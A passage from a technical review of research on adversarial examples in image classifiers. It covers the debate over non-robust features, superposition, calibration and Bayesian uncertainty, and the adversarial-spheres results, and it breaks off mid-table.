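The last row is the strongest evidence that the perturbations contain something a network can learn from. If they had no content and merely moved each image to a place where the first network's label was arbitrary, the new network could learn only from the visible content, which in this training set is consistently paired with the wrong label. It would learn to label cats "deer" and deer "dog", and its accuracy on ordinary test images would be close to zero. The network actually reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise deer from the faint changes that the attack had made to photographs of cats.

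Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes behind Restricted ImageNet's nine groups, so a network that labelled everything "dog" might get more than half of the test images right. But only about a tenth of the relabelled training images had the label "dog", so training on them would not have biased the new networks towards it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network merely has too much confidence in an arbitrary answer. But the experiment does not measure uncertainty, and someone who blames confidence estimation can accept the result and still argue that a good model should have low confidence on an image that combines the body of a cat with the faint pattern of a deer, since no training image does. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, took a related view in the article in Communications of the ACM, where he blamed the softmax layer for giving the network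 no way to refuse an answer. The narrower position is coherent, but it requires more of the uncertainty estimate. The model would have to detect a conflict between two sets of genuine evidence, even when one far outweighs the other in its own calculation.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until it produced the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered photographs produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on ordinary test images and 21.9% under attacks of size 0.5. Under the same attacks, an ordinary network has 0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one has 70.9%. Changing only the training data therefore provided some of the resistance of an adversarially trained network.

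### The replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the effect of the relabelling experiment with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The dispute has been about how to interpret the effect.

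Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations might carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, which is too little to change what a person sees. With random target labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but a shift of 0.1 towards the target gives it a small correlation that a new network can learn. To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier using only provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above the 10% expected from guessing, and Goh calls this a weak lower bound. With the next class as the target, it reached 6.8%, so the robust features were misleading there, as expected. The 63.3% result is therefore partly due to leakage, but Goh found no sign that leakage contributed to the 43.7% result.

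Nakkiran's objection goes further. In Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, he constructs perturbations that fool a network without containing anything useful about the target class. The attacker trains ten further networks $f_i$ on the same data and minimises

$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big]$$

The first term moves the attacked network $f$ towards the target class. The second keeps the ten other networks at the true label $y$, which removes whatever evidence for the target they would have recognised. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a freshly trained network, and also repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target:

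| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | New network's accuracy on true labels | Share of next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, up to 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, Euclidean size up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean size up to 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

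With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, as expected if the changes had no useful content. So both kinds of adversarial example exist, and standard attacks happen to find the kind with features. The construction shows that a network can give a wrong label that nothing in the data supports, which is what the confidence reading describes. It does not prove that the changes are empty, because its second term rewards extra evidence for the true class.

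Nakkiran also built a data set that, he argues, has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 images, including the mislabeled ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. As in Tanay and Griffin's similar problem, overfitting produced the adversarial examples without hidden patterns in the data.

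In *Discussion and Author Responses* by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the original team agreed that adversarial examples can also come from such bugs, and said it had never claimed otherwise. Fixing the bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as useful non-robust features exist and networks use them. This answer is sound, but it narrows the claim that adversarial examples are features. The claim is true of many of them, including those that standard attacks usually find, but not all.

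Nakkiran considers the definitions vacuous because every data set has non-robust features under them. Mixing a robust feature with something useless that an attacker can easily change is enough to create one. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also described such "contaminated" features. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this criticism of the definitions but denied that it applied to the experiment. In the set with next-class labels, an attack on a contaminated feature would change only its useless part, and the useful part would still indicate the original class. A network trained on that set would therefore learn the wrong association and do badly on ordinary images.

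Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have not been perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, kept the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these images alone classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly. Wallace also used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

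Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues accept the term but argue that the second network learns features from the first. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because most frogs in the training set have green backgrounds, and a second network could then learn that green suggests a frog. They add that Nakkiran's perturbed images carry the first network's labels just as faithfully, yet the second network learns nothing useful from them. Wallace's experiments therefore show that wrong labels can convey knowledge in several ways, but not why standard perturbations convey it when Nakkiran's do not.

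*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later challenged whether the non-robust features are "real". The researchers built one set of images from the features of an ordinary network and another from those of an adversarially trained one. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways, one using labels and three self-supervised. A self-supervised network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches, and only a linear classifier on top of it sees the labels. For CIFAR-10, every method trained on the robust set reached at least 79% of its accuracy with ordinary images. On the non-robust set, ordinary supervised training still worked well, but the worst method reached only 31% by the same measure.

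Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That description seems right, but it weakens the original argument less than their title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and a method trained without labels is unlikely to retain a faint pattern that mainly helps predict them. To explain an ordinary classifier's confident wrong answers, the pattern only needs to predict labels in ordinary training.

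Another finding by Li and colleagues weakens the claim that the data alone are responsible. When they used AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on networks trained with labels on such robust datasets, robust accuracy was as low as 2.2%. They suggest that both the data and the model contribute.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

A perturbation computed for one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture. On the non-robust-feature account, this happens because both networks learned the same faint patterns from the same kind of data.

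Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from this. They trained five architectures on the images perturbed using a ResNet-50 and labelled as the next class, then measured accuracy on ordinary test images. Architectures that scored higher should use features more like the ResNet-50's, so adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50 should fool ordinarily trained versions of them more often. The results matched this prediction. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the low end of the same trend, because they don't transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

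Li and colleagues add that the training task matters more than the architecture. Adversarial examples transferred well among three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a supervised and a self-supervised network of the same architecture. If adversarial examples do reflect a flaw in deep networks, this result supports placing the flaw in what networks learn rather than in how a particular architecture computes.

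Transfer also affects whether comparing several networks' answers can reveal a wrong one. In Nakkiran's tests with a budget of 8/255, a freshly trained network gave the attacker's chosen label 52.1% of the time under the standard attack. Agreement between two networks is poor evidence of a correct answer when both have learned the same patterns. Nakkiran's own perturbations fooled the fresh network only 0.8% of the time, so a comparison would expose nearly all of them, but an attacker can use the standard attack instead.

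Shared features in the data are not the only possible cause of transfer, however. Networks might also store what they learn in similar ways.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent many more properties of its input. Superposition is the hypothesis that the network represents them along directions that are not all at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks and suggested a link to adversarial examples. Two papers that first appeared in 2025 developed the link.

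The word "feature" has a different sense in this literature. It means a property that the network represents as a direction inside a layer, whether or not it predicts a label. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, a vector of length one, the layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, later parts of the network can project $h$ onto its direction:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

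The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with $v_j$. It is zero if the directions are at right angles. It also stays small if few features are active at once, which is why superposition normally works well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored in one dimension. If they are rarely active together, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout loses at least half of each one's variance.

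An attacker can make interference large on purpose. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores evidence for three classes:

$$v_{\text{dog}} = (1, 0), \quad v_{\text{cat}} = (0, 1), \quad v_{\text{truck}} = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

The truck direction overlaps with the cat direction by 0.8 and with the dog direction by −0.6, so any evidence for a truck raises the cat reading and lowers the dog reading. The correct label is the class with the most evidence, and the network picks the class with the highest reading.

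| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original image | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Network's reading | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Network's reading | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The attacker adds a little evidence for a truck, and the network's label changes from dog to cat. The evidence for dog and cat has not changed, and dog is still the correct answer. A person who did not know the network's directions for dog, cat and truck would think the change was unrelated to either animal. If those three directions were at right angles to each other, adding 0.20 for truck would change only the truck reading.

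Overlap is not always harmful. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, each class's reading would equal its own evidence minus half of the evidence for the other two, and the class with the most evidence would still have the highest reading. Vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as on how many there are.

### The two papers on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when features are active less often, so the researchers varied this frequency to control the amount of superposition. They then attacked the networks with changes of 10% of the average input size. Reconstruction became more vulnerable as superposition increased, except for a dip in vulnerability where features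 lay in opposite pairs. With a second attack designed for the individual features, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

They then reversed the experiment by training such networks adversarially, which then stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared directly, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

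Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly in a real image classifier, because nobody knows the full list of its features. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of learned directions, on versions of ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained with different budgets. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly to see whether robustness changed too. Superposition may also have fallen only as a side effect of adversarial training. If this training makes a network discard non-robust patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition would fall even if the robustness came from discarding those patterns.

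Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the correct answer is known after any change. The input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the network has to name the class with the most, after squeezing everything through $m$ dimensions. For a linear network they proved that the most effective change of a given Euclidean size, for an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, is

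$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the $m$ dimensions and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the example above, this gives changes to dog, cat and truck in the proportions −1, 1 and 1.4, so the unrelated class changes most. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all, because any change that switched the network's label also switched the correct one.

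Results from the same networks suggest that attacks can also transfer because correlations between classes lead separately trained networks to arrange their directions similarly. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred together in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When a stronger pattern of correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

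For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect all the other classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. The 2-dimensional network is rather artificial, since it classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89% for the 10-dimensional one. Attacks on the 10-dimensional network also succeeded, but overlap between class directions explains little about them.

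Some networks without a narrow layer behave similarly. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced a transformer's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples but not necessary. Their evidence from photographs covers only the last layer, so they cannot say how much interference in earlier layers contributes.

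### Rival or explanation

Ilyas and colleagues place the weakness in the data, where a faint pattern is easy to reverse however a network stores it. In the superposition account, the weakness comes from how the network stores features. A feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to those that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps with them. More dimensions might fix the weakness caused by superposition, but not the one in the data.

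For some adversarial examples, the two explanations conflict. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions resists every attack, so narrower networks are vulnerable because of compression rather than a hidden pattern in the data. These adversarial examples are bugs in the sense used in the Distill debate. Yet up to 98% of them transfer, so transfer alone cannot show that a perturbation contains useful features.

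Gorton and Lewis attribute the result of the relabelling experiment to superposition. They argue that a perturbation towards "deer" activates a mixture of interfering features that are each useful, so a new network can learn something from it. This is plausible, and the small example shows how it might work, since the best attack from dog to cat includes some real evidence for a cat. But they do not test the explanation experimentally. Like the older account, it also depends on the finding that the perturbations contain useful features, although superposition can explain how a small change activates those features and why the result looks like noise.

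Interference also lends some support to the confidence reading, because an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images never produce, as Stevinson and colleagues point out. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active autoencoder features for unaltered images and 351 for images perturbed by projected gradient descent. Monitoring this count could therefore be used to flag many such inputs as unfamiliar. However, the count was only 128 for the one-step attack, and neither attack was designed to keep it low.

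## The argument that a model with sound uncertainty would not be fooled

The jump in active features that Gorton and Lewis counted is a sign of unfamiliar input, but the outputs of ordinary classifiers do not reflect it. On the view that adversarial examples are a failure of confidence estimation, a sound classifier would give such input low confidence.

Whether sound uncertainty would stop attacks depends on what is wrong with the classifier's confidence. There are three possible problems, and fixing one does not fix the others. The classifier may be poorly calibrated, so that it gets far fewer than 90% of ordinary images right when it reports 90% confidence. It may lack epistemic uncertainty, so that its confidence does not depend on whether the training data contained anything like the input. Or it may have no way to abstain, so that it must pick a label however low its confidence is.

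### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration describes a model's average behavior over many inputs. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) names two common measures. The expected calibration error groups test inputs by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual labels. Both measures are usually computed on ordinary inputs.

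A classifier can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still have adversarial examples. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is either 1 or −1. Of the inputs with $x_1 = 1$, 99% are cats, and of those with $x_1 = -1$, 99% are dogs. The second number, $x_2$, is 0 in every ordinary input. A linear classifier computes the logarithm of the odds for "cat" as

$$4.6\,x_1 + 92\,x_2$$

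On ordinary inputs the second term is zero, so the classifier is always 99% confident and is right 99% of the time. Suppose an attacker takes a cat and lowers $x_2$ from 0 to −0.1. The output falls from 4.6 to −4.6, and the classifier labels the cat "dog" with 99% confidence. No calibration test on ordinary data would reveal the problem, since $x_2$ never varies there. This is an extreme case of the tilted border that Tanay and Griffin described.

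One could instead measure calibration on attacked inputs. Emde and colleagues show that attacks can make calibration much worse, and they derive bounds on how bad it can get for perturbations up to a given size. But calibration under the worst allowed perturbation is a kind of robustness, and good calibration on ordinary images does not guarantee it.

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that networks are generally most overconfident on the test images that are easiest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because predictions on its least robust images were relatively well calibrated.

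The cat-and-dog classifier lacks epistemic uncertainty. The data give no reason to prefer a weight of 92 on $x_2$ to a weight of −92, since both fit every ordinary input equally well. For the altered cat, the first weight gives "cat" a probability of 1% and the second gives it almost 100%. Averaging the two predictions gives about 50%, so a user who ignores answers below 90% would discard the result. The same threshold would not reject the original classifier's wrong answer, which has 99% confidence. Without a threshold, the averaged classifier still has to output a label, which is little better than chance.

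### Images with no right label

The view that adversarial examples are a failure of confidence estimation owed much of its early appeal to fooling images, which look meaningless to people but which a network confidently classifies as objects. It is reasonable to expect a network to label a perturbed image of a panda correctly, but a square of random static has no correct label, so the only correct response is "don't know".

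Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used artificial evolution to produce images that fool a network. They randomly changed a population of images and kept a changed image whenever it raised the network's confidence in some class. With LeNet, a small network that reads MNIST digits, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit, unrecognisable images that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

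AlexNet was harder to fool. Evolving images by changing individual pixels produced a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. Evolving regular patterns with symmetries and repetitions raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

Random noise was enough to fool classifiers trained on MNIST, without any search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a test on 10,000 such images in which any class probability above 0.5 counted as an error. A deep maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A softmax classifier without hidden layers made it on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%.

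Softmax has to divide a total probability of one among the ten digits, so it cannot reject an image by giving every digit a probability near zero. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore replaced it in a maxout network with ten separate outputs, which could all be low at once. The network still gave some digit more than 0.5 for 68% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 87.9%. Being unable to abstain accounted for some of the original errors, but most remained after the change.

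Nguyen and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by adding a class for fooling images and retraining the network. This failed on MNIST, where evolutionary search still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after each of 15 rounds of retraining, even when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the image generator. Of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of generator, it classified 45 as fooling images.

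Some of this evidence also supports the view that adversarial examples reveal a flaw in deep networks. Many of the evolved images contain something typical of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of objects. If so, a network that confidently labels an image of nothing but stitching a "baseball" has learned too little about baseballs, and its confidence is also too high.

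### The low-density hypothesis

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was about the kind of model. A discriminative classifier learns only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. It divides the whole of image space among its classes, including the vast parts that contain no images of anything, and it may be most confident deep inside a class's territory, far from any training image. A generative model learns the joint probability $p(x,y)$, from which one can also compute how probable the image itself is:

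$$p(x) = \sum_y p(x,y)$$

Fooling images should have a very low $p(x)$, so a user could discount their labels. Szegedy and colleagues had already guessed in 2013 that ordinary adversarial examples also lie in regions of low probability, and the same remedy might work for those.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) covers the general case of a Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on the data distribution. Such a classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but it can have them if the data leave gaps, because its labels in the gaps do not affect its error rate. In the cat-and-dog example, every input with $x_2 \ne 0$ is in a gap.

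Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked a generative model of MNIST digits, a type of Boltzmann machine that also classified well, and it mislabelled 97.5% of the perturbed digits. Learning the distribution of images therefore does not automatically make a model's labels robust. But they did not check whether the perturbed digits had a low $p(x)$, the test that Nguyen and colleagues proposed. Nguyen's group could not run that test on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to large photographs.

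### Radial-basis networks

One model in the 2014 experiments behaved much as the confidence reading recommends. A radial-basis network compares an input with a learned centre $\mu$ for each class:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x-\mu)^\top \beta\, (x-\mu)\big)$$

The matrix $\beta$ makes the exponent more negative as $x$ moves away from $\mu$, so the probability of the class goes to zero. A linear classifier instead becomes more confident as an input moves away from its decision boundary.

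Under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.25, a shallow radial-basis network mislabelled 55.4% of the MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. The radial-basis network's confidence can fall this low because its outputs need not add up to one, whereas the largest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 10%. On pure noise, the radial-basis network made no errors.

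However, the model's average confidence on unaltered test digits was only 60.6%. A threshold between 1.2% and 60.6% would probably separate many mistakes from many correct answers, but the averages do not show how many digits would fall on the wrong side. The attack also took a single step to raise the ordinary loss and did not search for confident mistakes.

The larger problem is generalisation. A radial-basis unit responds to a neighbourhood of one point, and shifting a digit by a few pixels may move it far from that point. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried to build deep networks with similar units, which might have learned to ignore such shifts, but every version with enough inhibition to resist attacks fitted even its training images badly.

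On digits perturbed to fool the maxout network, the radial-basis network gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong, well above chance. It seems to have responded to some of the same misleading evidence, but with far less confidence. This supports the view that the wrong labels come from a flaw in the networks, but also the view that better confidence estimates can help deal with them.

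### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith asked what a model would need in order to combine this caution with good generalisation. Their main example is the Bayesian neural network, in which each set of weights $\omega$ counts in proportion to how plausible it is given the training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Near the training data, the plausible networks must agree, because they all fit the data. Elsewhere they can differ, and where they do, their average prediction moves towards equal probabilities for all classes.

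Gal and Smith measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the weights and the unknown label, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights by being told the label of $x$:

$$I(\omega, y \mid D, x) = H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\omega \mid D)}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \omega)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, so the difference is large only when the networks are each fairly sure but contradict one another. The two cat-and-dog classifiers show how this works:

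| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | "Cat", weight 92 | "Cat", weight −92 | Average | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ambiguous animal (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Attacked cat (1, −0.1) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Entropy is equally high for the ambiguous animal and the attacked cat. Mutual information is high only for the attacked cat, because the two classifiers disagree only about that image. The uncertainty about the ambiguous animal is aleatoric.

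*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) demonstrates this difference by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging their pixels gives two overlaid digits, which look like nothing in the training set. Averaging their compressed codes from an autoencoder gives a plausible digit that could be read as either one. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information was clearly higher for the overlaid digits.

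The theorem itself concerns a classifier with two classes whose output $p(x)$, the probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. An answer is confident if $p(x)$ is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$, where $\tau$ might be 0.1. No training image has both labels. The argument then has four steps:

1. *Invariance.* Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all transformations that leave the label probabilities unchanged, such as shifting a digit slightly. The model must give the correct label, with probability exactly 1, to every training image and to every transformed version of one.
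2. *Continuity.* Since the output at each of these images is exactly 0 or 1 and cannot jump, there is a ball around the image in which the model stays confident in the same label.
3. *Uncertainty.* Outside all these balls, the mutual information must be higher than $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction exactly at the threshold. For $\tau = 0.1$ that is 0.47 bits.
4. *Conclusion.* An input inside a ball gets the same label as the image at its centre. For an input outside them all, the entropy of the prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so it too is above $H(\tau)$, and $p(x)$ must lie between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. The model is never both confident and wrong.

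The proof is valid, but it is short because its conditions already assume most of the conclusion. A model that is confident only near images it labels correctly has few chances to be confidently wrong.

Another weakness is that the continuity step guarantees only that each ball has some positive radius, which may be far smaller than the perturbation budget. A perturbed panda image can then fall outside the ball, and the theorem guarantees only that the model will be uncertain about it. An attacker could therefore force the model to reject as many panda images as they like.

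The proof also doesn't limit how large a ball may be. It treats every input in a ball as correctly labelled because the input has the same label as the image at the centre. If a ball around a photograph of a cat were large enough to contain photographs of dogs, the model would confidently call them cats. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that training a model too hard to ignore changes of a given size can make it ignore changes that alter the true class. An attacker can then change what a person sees while the model's label stays the same. So a model needs exactly the right invariances, since having too many also causes errors.

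### Digits with a known density

Testing the low-density hypothesis directly requires images whose probability is known. To make them, Gal and Smith trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit into a code of two numbers. They kept the codes for 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian bump on each code, and added up the bumps to get a probability density. Then they drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them into images.

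As they attacked an ordinary network trained on these images, the density of the images fell, even while the digits still looked much like the originals. This supports the hypothesis, although the design of the experiment made the result likely. Each image has 784 pixels but is generated from only two numbers, so almost any change to the pixels leads away from the images those numbers can produce.

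Gal and Smith then trained a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that samples networks from close to the correct distribution. Its mutual information was high where the density was low. They attacked it with the method that had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks, drawing a new network for every gradient step, and compared the results with random noise of the same size:

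| Network and budget | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after the attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

With a budget of 0.2, the attack fooled the ordinary network almost every time and left it more certain than noise did. The attack on the HMC network was only slightly more effective than noise, and the network became less certain. But noise alone changed the HMC network's label much more often than the ordinary network's. Some of the HMC network's resistance to attack thus came with greater sensitivity to harmless disturbances, which a user would see as rejected images.

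### Mistakes among the data themselves

The low-density hypothesis would fail if a network made adversarial mistakes on inputs that are as probable as any others. Experiments on photographs cannot settle this, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) therefore invented a problem whose distribution is known exactly, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*.

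The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and one with radius 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally probable, and the task is to identify which sphere a point is on. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

They then ran projected gradient descent with one change: they moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so it was always a legitimate data point with the same true label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

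No estimate of $p(x)$ could flag these errors, because the density is the same everywhere on the sphere. But 0.18 is the distance to the first wrong label the attack reached, where the network's confidence may be barely above one half. The network also makes confident mistakes on the spheres, but they may be further away.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the distances have to be small. If a model labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

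$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. But in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of it extends almost that far down. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10. To double that, the error rate has to fall below two in a million. Three quite different networks all came close to the best possible distance for their error rates.

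A simpler network shows how a model can be so accurate and still have these errors. It squares its hidden units, and its border is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where $z$ is a rotated version of the input. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Trained on 50 million points, it was. Trained on a million points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, yet well over half of the $\alpha_i$ were outside the range. For a typical point, the terms that are too large and those that are too small cancel. An attacker looks for a point where they do not. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss improved, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

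This looks like strong support for the view that adversarial examples are a flaw in the network, because the network has learned the wrong shape even though it gets the right answers. It is less clear how much of this applies to photographs. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% errors, the average distance was only 1.3. MNIST networks are therefore more fragile than the geometry requires.

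Gal and Smith replied that the sphere networks fail because they do not satisfy the invariance condition. Rotating a point never moves it to the other sphere, so a model with the right invariances must treat all points at the same radius alike. One training point from each sphere would then be enough to label both correctly. They compared four cases:

| Model | Confident mistakes on the spheres | Confident answers far from both spheres | Points on the spheres it accepts |
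|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | Nearly all |
| Rotation-invariant network | None | Possible | All |
| Ideal Bayesian network without the invariance | None | None | Only those near training points |
| Ideal Bayesian network with the invariance | None | None | All |

The reply is correct about the spheres, and it shows that uncertainty prevents confident mistakes, while invariance keeps the model from rejecting nearly everything. Distances in 500 dimensions show how much the model needs invariance. A random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from inner ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier therefore fails on the outer sphere, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out, whereas a suitable feature computed from the data gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack.

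Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested the reply with real calculations. They used 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions and a logistic regression on the squares of the input values, which can represent the true border exactly. For each way of fitting the weights, they searched the spheres for the point with the highest probability for the wrong class:

| Method | Average confidence in the true class on new points | Highest probability found for the wrong class |
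|---|---|---|
| A single set of weights | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 |
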